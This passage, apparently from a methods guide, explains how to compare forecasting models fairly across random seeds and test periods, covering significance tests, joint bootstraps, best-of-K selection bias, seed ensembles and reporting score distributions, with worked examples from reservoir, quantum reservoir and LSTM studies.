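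A Diebold-Mariano test on one draw accounts for variation across test periods but not across seeds. The seed's advantage aₛ is the same in every period, so it shifts d̄ but does not change ω̂². The test therefore compares two fitted models. Williams distinguishes comparing predictors, which are already fitted, from comparing the learning algorithms that produce them. Comparing predictors is appropriate for choosing between two fitted models for next month, but showing that echo state networks forecast better than LSTMs requires comparing the learning algorithms.

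Suppose that two types of model are equally good on average and have the variances above. A Diebold-Mariano test comparing one trained model of each type would find a significant difference about 13 percent of the time with 18 independent months of test data, and 47 percent of the time with 159. This error is more common with more months because the test becomes better at detecting which of the two trained models got the better seed.

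The Wilcoxon signed-rank test over seeds accounts for variation between seeds but not in the test data, because it uses one difference per seed, averaged over the test window. It ranks these differences by absolute size, adds up the ranks of the positive ones and compares the total with what random signs would produce. With five seeds, there are 2⁵ = 32 equally likely patterns of signs. The most extreme results are all positive and all negative, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32 = 0.0625. Five seeds therefore can't give a significant result at the 5 percent level, even if they all favor the same model. The smallest possible p-value is 0.031 with six seeds and 2/1,024, or about 0.002, with ten.

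Such a p-value accounts for variation between seeds but not between test sets, since every seed is tested on the same months. For the two equally good models, a test over seeds on 18 independent months would find a false difference about a quarter of the time with ten seeds and 70 percent of the time with 100. Extra seeds only make it more certain which model did better in those months. The Wilcoxon test also uses only the order of the differences, not their exact sizes. With ten seeds, the largest loss gets rank 10 whether it is slightly larger than the next one or a hundred times larger, so the test can favour a model with a worse average.

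A simple calculation covers both sources:

1. Average d(s,t) over seeds for each period, and calculate the Diebold-Mariano standard error √(ω̂²/T) from the resulting series.
2. Average d(s,t) over periods for each seed, and divide the standard deviation of these averages by √S.
3. Square the two standard errors, add them and take the square root.

The result is slightly too large because it counts the interaction twice. If the two models use unrelated seeds, the second standard error is instead the combined spread from the previous section divided by √S.

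Step 2 is impossible for a model with only one run. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of language models, pools the variance across seeds from the models trained more than once and applies it to those trained only once. This is better than assuming zero variance, but it requires the models to have similar spreads. In Abraha and Lucet's comparison of forecasting models, one model's spread was about 60 times another's, so a variance pooled across architectures could be badly wrong.

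### When pairing by seed helps

Scoring both models on the same test periods is almost always worthwhile. Pairing them by seed helps only if they share random numbers that affect both in a similar way. If their scores have a correlation of r across seeds, the variance of the difference is

σA² + σB² − 2rσAσB

If two models' scores have the same standard deviation σ across seeds and a correlation of r = 0.8, the standard deviation of their difference is 0.63σ, compared with 1.41σ if the scores were uncorrelated. The comparison then needs only a fifth as many seeds for the same precision.

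Two readouts trained on the same reservoir meet this condition of shared randomness, as do the two methods compared in *Sequential Bootstrap for Out-of-Bag Error Estimation*. Within each of that paper's 100 seeds, the methods share the initial random state, the data split and the order of model fitting, so they differ only in how they resample.

When an LSTM and an echo state network are run with the same seed number, the correlation r between their scores is probably close to zero. Bouthillier and colleagues recommend pairing when in doubt because it shouldn't hurt, but with few seeds and r near zero, pairing slightly reduces the test's power. With five seeds per model, a paired t-test has 4 degrees of freedom and requires a difference of 2.78 standard errors for significance, while an unpaired test has 8 and requires 2.31.

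Pairing can also make one model appear to succeed because the other had a bad run. The sensor-fault benchmark simulates eight types of fault and divides each model's error under its worst fault by its normal error. For the transformer PatchTST on the Beijing data, this ratio was 1.38, 3.46 and 1.35 under three seeds. The benchmark compares each method for improving robustness with a baseline trained under the same seed. Combining several models into an ensemble appeared to lower the ratio by 2.08 under the second seed, mostly because the baseline had a bad run and the ensemble did not. The ensemble lowered the ratio by only 0.01 under the first seed and raised it by 0.56 under the third.

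A program that deliberately shares randomness between models should use a separate generator for each component, such as the reservoir weights and the minibatch order. With a single generator, one extra random draw in one model changes every number that follows.

### Resampling seeds and blocks of time together

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the observed results. To cover both sources, it has to resample seeds and periods together. It should also draw periods in blocks of consecutive months, because drawing single months would destroy the serial correlation. This small table of loss differences shows how it works:

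| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Month 5 | Month 6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 1 | 4 | 3 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2.0 |
| Seed 2 | 2 | 3 | −2 | −3 | 1 | 5 | 1.0 |
| Seed 3 | 1 | 0 | −3 | −4 | 0 | 3 | −0.5 |

The overall average is 0.83 in favour of A. With blocks of two months, the procedure is:

1. Draw three seeds with replacement, for example 1, 3 and 3.
2. Draw three starting months with replacement, for example 3, 5 and 3. This gives months 3, 4, 5, 6, 3 and 4. A block that starts in month 6 continues with month 1.
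3. Use the same months for every seed drawn, and average the differences. Seed 1 contributes a total of 4 and seed 3 contributes −11 twice, so the average is −18/18 = −1.0.
4. Repeat the first three steps about 10,000 times.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the averages as a 95 percent interval. If it excludes zero, the difference is significant at the 5 percent level.

Over all possible resamples of this table, the standard deviation of the average is 0.59 when only the seeds change, 1.10 when only the months change and 1.26 when both do. An interval based on seeds alone would be less than half as wide as it should be. If the models use unrelated seeds, step 1 draws a separate set of seeds for each model, but both models still use the same months.

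Real data need longer blocks, which should cover the period over which the differences are correlated and be at least as long as the forecast horizon. A window of 159 months divides into about 13 blocks of 12 months, which is just about workable. An 18-month window gives one and a half blocks, too few to show how much the average varies between periods. Having few seeds causes a similar problem. With five seeds, the bootstrap understates the seed variance by about a fifth, because it divides by the number of seeds instead of by one less than that number.

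Mahmood, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Longer Records, Broader Invariance*, show how much resampling seeds as well as test data can change a conclusion. They trained models on home sensor records and tested how well the models' internal representations predicted each person's next few days of behaviour. Their participants correspond to the test months here. With scores averaged over five seeds, one effect of 0.0037 had an interval from 0.0004 to 0.0075, which excludes zero. When they resampled the seeds too, the interval ran from −0.0031 to 0.0128, which includes zero.

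### Testing several models

Holm's method controls the risk of false positives across several comparisons and is never stricter than the Bonferroni correction. It sorts m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1) and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The count m should include every horizon and error measure for which the forecaster would have reported a win.

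This correction also raises the minimum number of seeds for a Wilcoxon test. For the 15 pairs among six models, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.0033. The lowest possible p-value with nine seeds is 0.0039, so the test needs at least ten. A study that only compares one new model with five rivals has a threshold of 0.01, which eight seeds can reach.

A joint bootstrap can correct for multiple comparisons. Each resample uses the same months for every model, and the program records the largest deviation of any pair's difference from its original value, measured in standard errors. The 95th percentile of these deviations replaces 1.96 as the threshold for all pairs. This threshold is usually less strict than Bonferroni's because comparisons that share a model are correlated. Williams describes another option, the model confidence set, which removes models one at a time until the remaining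 models no longer differ significantly. It suits comparisons with several near-ties.

### Varying several sources at once

Results also vary for reasons other than the seed and the test period. In 2021, Bouthillier and colleagues measured several sources of variance separately on five tasks involving images, language and protein binding. For each source within training, they made 200 runs in which only that source changed. Resampling the data caused the most variance. The starting weights generally caused less than half as much, and the order of the training examples and repeating the search for good settings each caused about as much as the starting weights.

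They then asked how well an average over k runs estimates a model's performance when some of these choices stay fixed. Runs that share a choice are correlated. If each run has variance σ² and the average correlation between runs is ρ, the variance of their average is

σ²/k + ((k − 1)/k) · ρσ²

The first term disappears as k grows, but the second approaches ρσ². The average of an unlimited number of correlated runs is therefore only as precise as the average of about 1/ρ independent ones. When the researchers varied only the starting weights, 100 runs were equivalent to no more than about two independent ones, even on the most favourable task. When they varied everything except the search for settings, 100 runs were equivalent to between 2 and 100 independent ones, depending on the task. Those 100 runs took 21 hours, compared with 1,070 hours when each run had its own search.

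Fixing the test window has the same effect as fixing a choice in training. In the example with 18 independent months, the shared time term is 0.005 of a total single-run variance of 0.024, so ρ is 0.21. Averaging over unlimited seeds on that window therefore gives about the same variance as averaging five runs that each have their own seed and their own 18 months. With correlated months, the equivalent number of runs is only 2.4.

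PatchTST's ratio of 3.46 in the sensor-fault benchmark shows why a comparison should include the search for settings. The benchmark's seeds controlled the search as well as the training. Under the second seed, the search chose a wide network with a high learning rate. Of the fourteen configurations with validation errors within 3 percent of the best, the four with wide networks and high learning rates had an average ratio of 2.39, compared with 1.33 for the other ten. The problem was not visible in the normal error, which stayed between 0.330 and 0.338 under all three seeds. Retraining only the settings chosen under the first seed might never have revealed it.

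Bouthillier and colleagues' test uses their rule that a better model should win at least 75 percent of single comparisons. It bootstraps pairs of runs to get an interval for the probability that A beats B. A counts as better if the lower end is above 0.5 and the upper end is above 0.75. They calculate that with 29 pairs, the test would miss such a difference only 5 percent of the time. If all 29 pairs use the same test window, though, the interval leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of window, as would a Wilcoxon test on the same pairs.

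They assumed independent observations, so they could assign examples to training and test sets at random. In a time series, a random split would let the model train on months later than those it has to forecast. The closest equivalent is to move the forecast origin (the last month the model may use), refit the model with a new seed each time and score it on the months that follow.

### Do lucky seeds stay lucky?

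Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, argues that most variation between seeds is weak evidence of differences in model quality. Jordan trained an image classifier 60,000 times for each of several training lengths and divided the 10,000 test images into two halves. Among runs trained for 64 passes through the data, the best quarter on the first half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the second. The best run on the first half was not above average on the second.

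The test-set accuracy of these runs had a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. It would be 0.145 if each network's errors on different images were independent. From the small excess, Jordan estimated that accuracy on unlimited new images would have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points. In the notation above, the lasting advantage aₛ is close to zero, and nearly all the seed spread comes from the interaction cₛₜ, which averages out with more test data.

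On this account, the variance does little harm to someone who wants a good model, and searching for a lucky seed is a waste of time. But the variance can still mislead someone comparing models. The difference in score between two equally good classifiers, each run once, would have a standard deviation of 0.21 points on that test set. With 18 independent test cases instead of 10,000, the standard deviation would be about 24 times larger.

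The argument also depends on training the models fully. After only four passes through the training data, the standard deviation between runs was 0.56 points on the test set and an estimated 0.52 on unlimited new images, so the runs that scored higher really were better. Jordan found the same when fine-tuning BERT-Large, a language model whose training sometimes fails. The standard deviations there were 2.24 and 2.08 points. The quantum LSTM that failed on some seeds with 92 training pairs is probably a similar case, since a failed network would do badly on other months too.

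There is even less reason to expect equal quality from reservoirs, because training never changes their random weights. The quantum reservoir with a ridge readout in Maheshwari and colleagues' study provides a rough check. Its average MSE was 0.01395 over 159 test months. If its draws differed only through independent luck from month to month, the earlier formula for seed spread implies a spread in RMSE of at most 0.0066, however much of the error is draw variance. The observed spread was 0.0116, so independent luck can explain at most about a third of the variance across seeds, assuming normal deviations of equal size in every month. The rest must come from draws that were better or worse for long stretches of the test window, or for all of it.

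Jordan's two halves came from the same collection of images, whereas a forecast always concerns a later period than the training data. Across 1,000 classifiers trained on photographs, the estimated standard deviation on unlimited new data was 0.034 points for similar photographs and 0.257 for sketches. A change in a series' level or trend could similarly increase the spread among forecasting models trained with different seeds.

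Serial correlation makes a seed's lucky results look like a lasting advantage. A seed whose forecasts are too high in March will often forecast too high in April, so it can do well in both halves of a test window without being better in the long run. Jordan's argument probably applies best to averages over large collections of series, such as Häußer's quarterly results, where no seed led on more than one error measure.

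A forecaster can check a model by scoring many seeds on two stretches of data, separated by a gap long enough for the serial correlation to fade. The covariance between the two sets of scores estimates the variance of the seeds' lasting advantage. With 20 seeds, the correlation between the sets must exceed 0.44 to be significant at the 5 percent level. With 200 seeds, a practical number for most reservoirs, the threshold is 0.14.

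### When to vary something other than the seed

Comparing the two standard errors in the simple calculation shows whether more seeds are worth running. If the squared standard error from seeds is a quarter of the squared standard error from time, even an unlimited number of further seeds would reduce the total standard error by only 11 percent. In that case, adding test data is a better use of resources.

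A claim about one series should be tested at more forecast origins. The results of Mahata and colleagues on starting points suggest that a single origin can mislead however many seeds are used. If 20 runs are available, 20 seeds at one origin do not reduce the time term in the variance. One new seed at each of 20 origins reduces all three terms, though by less than a factor of 20 if the test periods overlap or are correlated. However, using one seed per origin does not show how much of the variation comes from the seed, which would require two or three seeds per origin.

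New data splits make sense when the data consist of many separate units, such as gas wells. Abraha and Lucet's two best ensembles swapped ranks when both the split of wells and the training runs changed. Running the same seeds on each split would have helped separate the two effects.

A claim that one method generally forecasts better than another requires more series, preferably from different sources. *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) compared 13 forecasting methods on 13 datasets. By choosing which four datasets to use, a researcher could have made 46 percent of the methods look like the best and put 77 percent in the top three. Testing on six datasets instead of three reduced the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40 percent, whereas running more seeds would not have addressed that risk.

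When a pretrained model gives everyone the same forecasts, only the test data can vary. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, criticise fixed test sets as a single snapshot and generate new test cases from existing ones, for example by strengthening a trend or seasonal pattern already in the data. This can show whether a ranking depends on such patterns. But altered copies of one test window are not independent observations, so a bootstrap should draw the original window and all its copies together.

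## Selecting one draw or averaging many

A forecaster who has run 100 draws of a model has 100 forecasts for every month but needs only one. One option is *best-of-K selection*, which means reporting only the best-scoring of K draws. Another is a *seed ensemble*, which is the average of the forecasts from several draws of the same model.

### How far the best draw falls below the average

Suppose the scores are normal across seeds, with mean μ and seed spread σ. One draw has an error above μ + zσ with probability 1 − Φ(z), so all K draws do with probability

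[1 − Φ(z)]ᴷ

This is also the probability that the lowest of the K errors is above μ + zσ, which gives the full distribution of the best score. Its mean is μ − e(K)·σ, where e(K) depends only on the number of draws:

| Draws, K | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e(K) | 0.56 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 1.87 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

On average, the error of the best of 100 draws is about 2.5 seed spreads below the mean error, and 95 percent of the time it is between 1.8 and 3.5 spreads below.

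The advantage grows slowly with K but in direct proportion to the seed spread. If two models both average 1.00 and have seed spreads of 0.05 and 0.01, the best of 100 draws scores about 0.875 for the first and 0.975 for the second. Choosing the best draw by its score on the test data therefore favors the less stable model, and the comparison is unfair even if both models get the same number of draws.

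Real scores are rarely quite normal. Errors have a lower limit, so the best draw may be less than 2.5 spreads below the mean. Failures also make the formula inaccurate. In the earlier example of a model that scores 1.00 on 95 percent of seeds and 3.00 on the rest, the best draw scores 1.00, only 0.23 spreads below the average of 1.10. Selection also hides the failures, which is the larger problem in this example. Even with two draws, the better one is a failure only one time in 400.

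### One hundred quantum reservoirs

Li, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues (2025) generated 100 quantum reservoirs and reported the best one in *Quantum Reservoir Computing for Realized Volatility Forecasting*. They forecast the monthly volatility of the S&P 500, measured as the logarithm of the square root of the month's summed squared daily returns. They fitted each model to a window of about 571 months, forecast the next month, then moved the window forward one month and repeated the process. This gave 245 test forecasts, from August 1997 to December 2017.

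The reservoir consists of ten simulated qubits. Some of them take in a month's predictors, such as past volatility, while the others carry information from earlier months. After three months of inputs, one measurement per qubit gives ten features for a ridge readout. Only the 45 connection strengths, one for each pair of qubits, are random.

This version is called QR1. QR2 adds ten more features from a second run of the same reservoir with a shorter final step. Li and colleagues call QR2 an "ensemble reservoir", but it feeds all 20 features into one readout and does not average forecasts, so it is not a seed ensemble.

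| Model | MSE, one month ahead | MSE, five months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| QR2 | 0.1030 | 0.1663 |
| QR1 | 0.1050 | 0.1556 |
| Classical reservoir with economic predictors | 0.1089 | 0.1667 |
| ARMAX, an autoregressive moving-average model with economic predictors | 0.1145 | 0.2134 |
| AR3, an autoregression on the last three months | 0.1178 | 0.2134 |
| LSTM with economic predictors | 0.1185 | 0.2200 |
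| Classical reservoir, past volatility only | 0.1441 | 0.1528 |

QR2 had the lowest error one month ahead, but a classical reservoir had the lowest five months ahead.

QR2's one-month lead over the better classical reservoir is 0.0059, which divided by 2.51 gives 0.0024. So even if the average QR2 draw were no better than the classical reservoir, the best of 100 draws could show this lead with a seed spread of only 0.0024, about 2 percent of the error. The lead over ARMAX would require a spread of 0.0046.

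A spread of 0.0024 would not be surprising. By the earlier formula for seed spread, a draw variance of only 0.0031, or 3 percent of the MSE, would produce it over 245 independent months. Two draws' forecasts would then typically differ by 0.08 on the logarithmic scale, about a quarter of the typical forecast error of 0.33. In Maheshwari and colleagues' revenue study, the quantum reservoir with a ridge readout had a much larger seed spread, about 20 percent of its MSE, but it had only four qubits and a different design.

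Li and colleagues don't report the spread across their 100 reservoirs or state which data they used to choose the best one. The score of 0.103 is free of selection bias if they used only months before the forecasts. But if they used the 245 test months, selection alone could explain the lead over the classical reservoir. The average MSE of all 100 draws would show whether a typical quantum reservoir is better than the classical one.

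They defend their choice by noting that they also reported the LSTM at its best. Selecting among the classical models too would cancel part of the bias, and they did this by trying 20 sizes of LSTM and 20 sizes of classical reservoir, from 10 to 200 units, and keeping the most accurate size of each. If the 20 classical reservoirs differed only by luck and had the same spread as the quantum ones, the error of the best would be 1.87 spreads below their average. The quantum reservoir's extra advantage from selection would then be only 0.64 spreads, and the seed spread would have to be 0.0092, or about 8 percent of the error, to explain the gap.

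But the 20 sizes probably differ in quality as well as luck, so fewer of them could plausibly get the best score. The classical scores may also have no selection bias, since Li and colleagues describe choosing their machine-learning models' settings by cross-validation within the training window. The defence doesn't apply to ARMAX and AR3, which have no random draws to choose from.

### Testing a selected draw

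The Diebold-Mariano test assumes that the forecaster chose both models without looking at the test data. If the forecaster used the same data to pick the best of 100 draws, the average loss difference includes selection bias, and the standard error doesn't account for it.

In the volatility study, QR2's lead had a p-value of 0.296 against the better classical reservoir and 0.111 against ARMAX, so neither lead is significant even without a correction. Against AR3, the p-value was 0.014. The gap was 0.0148 and the test statistic was 2.47, which implies a standard error of 0.0060. If the choice had been based on the test months and the seed spread were 0.0024, about 0.0059 of the gap would be selection bias. The remaining 0.0089 is 1.5 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.14. QR2's lead over a simpler autoregression that uses only the last month would remain significant after the same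 correction, with a p-value of about 0.005.

Selecting the best draw also raises the risk of a false positive. If the quantum and classical reservoirs were equally good on average and the seed spread were 0.0024, the best of 100 quantum reservoirs would appear significantly better in the test about 18 percent of the time, instead of 2.5 percent.

A valid test has to repeat the selection:

1. Save the monthly losses of all 100 draws, and subtract each draw's average lead over the benchmark so that no draw has an advantage.
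2. Resample blocks of months, pick the best draw in the new sample and record its lead.
3. Repeat step 2 thousands of times. The original winner's lead is significant at the 5 percent level if it is larger than 95 percent of the recorded leads.

White's reality check, a test from econometrics, requires the forecasts of every draw, so a study that saved only the best draw's forecasts can't use it.

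### Choosing on a validation period

Selection is legitimate when the test data play no part in it. The usual way is to reserve a validation period between the training and test periods:

1. Give every model with a random element the same number of draws, and fit each draw on the training period.
2. For each model, choose the draw with the lowest error in the validation period.
3. Refit that draw on the training and validation periods together, and score it on the test period.
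4. Repeat the whole procedure with new sets of seeds and report all the results.

The last step matters because the best of 100 draws on validation data is also a random result, and it would vary with a different set of seeds. A less stable model may still gain more from this selection, but the gain is real because it appears in data that didn't influence the choice.

The size of the gain depends on how much of the difference between draws lasts. Suppose that the draws' long-run MSEs have a variance of a², and that luck adds independent noise with a variance of c²/m to a score over m validation months. The best of K draws then looks better than average by e(K)·√(a² + c²/m), but its expected lasting advantage is

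e(K) · a² / √(a² + c²/m)

With a² = 0.01, c² = 0.16 and 100 draws, the results are:

| Validation months | Apparent advantage | Lasting advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.48 | 0.13 |
| 18 | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| 158 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

With six months of validation data, nearly three-quarters of the selected draw's apparent advantage disappears on new data. Serial correlation increases this loss because it effectively shortens the validation period. If a² is close to zero, as it was for Jordan's fully trained image classifiers, selection gains almost nothing, however many draws there are.

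A longer validation period leaves less data for training. Setting aside 18 of 96 months, for example, removes almost a fifth of the history. Refitting in step 3 brings those months back, but it works better for reservoir and random-feature models, which keep the features that did well, than for LSTMs, which may become substantially different models when retrained.

Another approach uses validation data to choose only the settings, then reports the average over many draws. Pandey (2026), in *When Classical Baselines Are Tuned as Carefully as the Quantum Model*, did this with a reservoir of about ten qubits, the same type as in the volatility study. Pandey gave each model the same tuning budget and used the test data only for the final scores.

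In one experiment, the models forecast ten artificial series in which the effect of the last value switched between positive and negative at random times. Pandey ran ten reservoir seeds on each series. The scores below are RMSEs divided by the standard deviation of the series, so always forecasting the average would score about 1.

| Model | Average score over 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Tuned ESN | 0.720 |
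| Linear model | 0.750 |
| Quadratic model | 0.762 |
| Quantum reservoir with feedback | 0.787 |
| Quantum reservoir without feedback | 1.020 |

The quantum reservoir worked only with feedback, which lets the measurements at one step influence the next input. Even then, the ESN beat it in 92 of the 100 runs. A study that compared only the two quantum versions would have missed this and reported a success.

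Pandey treated the 100 runs as independent and obtained a p-value of about 10⁻²¹, which is far too small because the runs share ten series and ten reservoir seeds. But even if all the variation came from the ten series, the p-value would be about 0.005, so the ESN's lead is still convincing for series of this kind.

### Averaging the forecasts

A seed ensemble avoids the problem of identifying the best draw. By the mean-error identity, the expected MSE of an ensemble of K independent draws is

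B + V/K

where B is the MSE of the fully averaged forecast and V is the draw variance. Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles*, use the same formula for random-feature models. With B = 0.9 and V = 0.1, the expected error is 1.0 for a single draw, 0.91 for ten and 0.901 for 100. Most of the benefit comes from the first few draws.

The seed spread falls more slowly, roughly as 1/√K. If deviations are normal and independent, as assumed earlier, the spread over 18 test months is 0.145 for a single draw, 0.045 for ensembles of ten and 0.014 for ensembles of 100. An ensemble of ten therefore still needs its own seed spread when it beats another model by only a small margin. A forecaster with 100 draws can estimate that spread by dividing them into ten separate ensembles of ten.

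A few draws are also enough to predict how much averaging will reduce the MSE. If V̂ is the sample variance of the forecasts across draws, averaged over the test months, the expected MSE of a K-draw ensemble is about the average MSE of the single draws minus V̂(1 − 1/K).

When draws differ mainly through month-to-month luck, averaging them lowers the expected error, but selecting one does not. An average over all draws can't be expected to beat B, so selection can do better if a few draws suit the series unusually well and the validation data can identify them. In the tanh example, some value of w between 0.5 and 2 forecasts the outcome exactly, but the single training point gives no information about which.

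One failed draw can also spoil the average of a small ensemble. If one forecast out of ten is 60 units too high, the average is 6 units too high even when the other nine are perfect. The median of the draws resists such failures, but the B + V/K formula doesn't apply to it.

Averages can also be too smooth. If several draws forecast the same cycle with different timing, their peaks and troughs partly cancel. In a chaotic system, forecasts from different draws eventually become unrelated, and their average settles near the long-run mean. That average keeps the squared error low but poorly predicts the height of the next peak.

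### How many draws an ensemble needs

Some users care more about getting the same forecast when they rerun the program than about a small gain in accuracy. Williams and Schuler (2026), in *Improving reproducibility by controlling random seed stability in machine learning based estimation*, call a method seed-stable if two runs on the same data differ by at least ε with probability at most δ. They achieve this with subbagging, which trains several models, each with its own seed and on a random part of the data, and averages their predictions.

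For outcomes scaled to lie between 0 and 1, their guarantee requires

K ≥ [log(2k/δ)/ε²] · (4v² + 2ε/3)

where k is the number of predictions and v² is the largest variance of a single model's prediction across seeds and subsamples. That variance can never exceed 1/4. For one prediction with ε = δ = 0.1, the worst case requires 320 models.

Williams and Schuler tested this with a small neural network, a dataset of 100 observations and 1,000 seeds. Without subbagging, 75 percent of pairs of runs differed by more than 0.1 in their prediction for the same new case. With 320 subsamples, no pair did. Their main application is estimating causal effects, but the guarantee requires only independent draws and predictions between 0 and 1, so it also covers a plain seed ensemble trained on all the data.

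A forecaster who has estimated the standard deviation s of the forecasts across draws can use a normal approximation instead:

K = 2z²s²/ε²

where z is 1.96 for 95 percent. Suppose that sales forecasts for next month have a standard deviation of 50 units across draws. For two ensembles to agree within 10 units 95 percent of the time, each needs about 192 draws.

Subbagging smooths out the effect of individual observations as well as that of the seed, but it gives each model less data to learn from, which could be a serious loss for a short series. In the neural-network experiment, each model trained on about 66 observations. With a reservoir, deleting months from the input would disrupt its memory. Running the full series through the reservoir and leaving months out only when fitting the readout avoids this problem.

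Stability doesn't imply accuracy. If every draw misses a change in the market, the ensemble will reliably miss it too.

### One large model or many small ones

Ten models with 120 features use as many features as one model with 1,200. For random features without a ridge penalty, the earlier formula shows which is better. If M features are divided equally among K models and each has at least two more features than the N training points, the draw variance of the ensemble is

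K̃ · yᵀK⁻¹y / [M − K(N + 1)]

Here K̃ and the matrix K⁻¹ come from the kernel, as before, while the K in the denominator is the number of models. Each model in effect uses up N + 1 features before the rest can reduce the variance. With 100 training points, 1,200 features in total and the same data assumptions as in the earlier table, the results are:

| Models | Features per model | Draw variance of the ensemble | Mean squared error |
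|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 | 0.045 | 0.545 |
| 2 | 600 | 0.050 | 0.550 |
| 4 | 300 | 0.063 | 0.563 |
| 10 | 120 | 0.263 | 0.763 |

Splitting the features between two models barely increases error, but with ten models, each has 120 features, close to the 100 at which error peaks.

Ruben and colleagues prove a more general result for random-feature ridge regression. When the total number of features is fixed and each ensemble size uses its best ridge penalty, the expected error is lowest for a single large model and rises as the features are split among more models. At equal bias, enlarging one model reduces variance faster than adding models. The proof relies on a Gaussian approximation to the features and assumes the best penalty, which a forecaster can only estimate.

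Their experiments on image classification, with 1,024 features in total, matched the theory. They also found that ensembles came close to the best error over a wider range of penalties. A forecaster with a short validation period may choose a poor penalty, so an ensemble of moderately large models could be safer than one very large model.

Very small models are a bigger problem because they may have too few features to represent the pattern in the data, in which case averaging reduces their variance but not their shared error. The theorem doesn't cover reservoirs, whose units depend on each other, so a forecaster would have to test whether one reservoir of 400 units beats ten of 40. If all units within each reservoir are connected, the large one takes more computation to run, because it has 160,000 recurrent weights and the ten small ones have 16,000 in total.

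### What 500 draws achieve in stock-return forecasting

The market-timing study *Overparametrized models with posterior drift* uses 500 draws of a 600-feature model and shows when a large ensemble is useful. If the training window is 12 months, as in related work on stock returns, and we assume independent normal features and noise-free outcomes, the variance of a single model's forecast across draws is about 2 percent of the averaged forecast's squared error.

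Even a small draw variance matters because stock returns are very hard to predict. If the predictors could reduce the squared error by 1 percent, a draw variance of 2 percent would more than cancel the gain. Averaging ten draws would cut the draw variance to 0.2 percent, and averaging 500 would cut it to 0.004 percent. Because each model has far more features than training months, one model with all 300,000 features would have nearly the same draw variance as the ensemble.

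Averaging removes only the seed's influence. The strategy, which scales its investment in the market to the forecast, earned an average of about 4 percent a month over the full sample, but about 7 percent in 2005–2019 and only 0.5 percent in 1975–1989. Coqueret and Laguerre attribute part of this instability to changes in the relationship between the predictors and returns, which averaging more draws can't correct.

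### Comparing ensembles with single draws

An ensemble is a different model from a single draw. It has a lower expected squared error and varies less between seeds, but takes more computation. A fair comparison is therefore between ensembles, or between the average scores of single draws, though a deterministic benchmark needs no ensemble. Abraha and Lucet, for example, compared their five-network ensemble for gas wells with a PatchTST ensemble of the same size.

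Scoring a single draw or an average of many can change which model wins. In Maheshwari and colleagues' study, single draws of the quantum reservoir with a ridge readout had an average MSE of 0.01395, compared with 0.01036 for SARIMA, the deterministic benchmark. If draw variance accounts for more than 26 percent of the reservoir's error, a large enough ensemble of the same reservoirs would beat SARIMA. Calculating the draw variance requires the individual forecasts, so the published scores aren't enough to tell whether it would. Both rankings could be correct, since one would apply to a single reservoir and the other to an ensemble.

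Forecasters can compare models fairly by giving each one the same number of draws or the same computing time, but these two standards can lead to very different comparisons. In that study, training one full-size LSTM took as long as training more than 300 reservoirs. Either standard is defensible if the forecaster chooses it beforehand and reports the choice.

### Removing or reducing the randomness

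Some random models have a deterministic equivalent. For paired sine and cosine features like those in the market-timing study, the large-model limit is kernel ridge regression with a kernel proportional to

exp(−γ²‖G − G′‖²/2)

where G and G′ are the predictors in two different months. With 12 training months, a forecaster could solve this regression with a 12-by-12 matrix and no seeds at all. For independent features, the average over many 600-feature models would be nearly the same as this regression with a ridge penalty at most about 2 percent larger.

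Coqueret and Laguerre cite Fallahgoul's warning that practitioners often rescale the features within each training window, which breaks the link to this particular kernel. They also cite Nagel's finding that the apparently complex model reduces to a simple kernel regression, and that the resulting strategy amounts to following recent trends while adjusting for volatility.

Reservoirs can also work without random weights, as in the deterministic echo state networks mentioned earlier. A forecaster can even replace the reservoir with products of recent inputs. Pandey tried this on five linked Hénon maps, a standard chaotic system with quadratic equations. When the maps were moderately linked, the quadratic model had an error of 0.335, compared with 0.766 for the quantum reservoir. Adding the quantum features to the quadratic model reduced its error by less than 3 percent. The quadratic model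 had a strong advantage on this task because it contained the true equations. On the switching series, the same kind of model still beat the quantum reservoir but lost to the ESN.

In trained networks, the loss function can discourage dependence on the seed. For example, a forecaster can train two copies from different seeds together and minimise

(y − f₁)² + (y − f₂)² + c(f₁ − f₂)²

where f₁ and f₂ are their forecasts and c controls the penalty for disagreement. With a short history, both copies may fit the training data exactly, as the two tanh curves did, and the penalty then has no effect at those points. It can still help at other plausible inputs, because measuring disagreement doesn't require an outcome. If c is too large, the copies may agree on a poor forecast, so the forecaster should choose c on validation data and then measure the seed spread again with new pairs of seeds.

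## Reporting a distribution over seeds

Running several seeds gives several scores for each model, but many papers report only one score or an average. This can hide a large spread across seeds, a failed run or a result that another seed would reverse.

### Where the practice came from

The best-known early case for publishing more than one score comes from language processing. In *Reporting Score Distributions Makes a Difference*, Reimers and Gurevych (2017) reran two LSTM systems that find the names of people, places and organisations in text, changing only the seed. The developers of each system had published a single F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which higher is better. Ma and Hovy had the higher score and had concluded that their system was significantly better than the one by Lample and colleagues.

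| System | Published F1 | Reruns | Lowest | Median | Highest | Seed spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and Hovy | 91.21 | 86 | 89.99 | 90.64 | 91.00 | 0.24 |
| Lample and colleagues | 90.94 | 41 | 90.19 | 90.81 | 91.14 | 0.18 |

The reruns reversed the published order. If we treat the medians as means, the reversal formula gives a 28 percent chance that one run of each system ranks the weaker one first. Ma and Hovy's published score is higher than the score of any of the 86 reruns. They may have had a lucky run or used slightly different software, but we can't tell which from the reruns.

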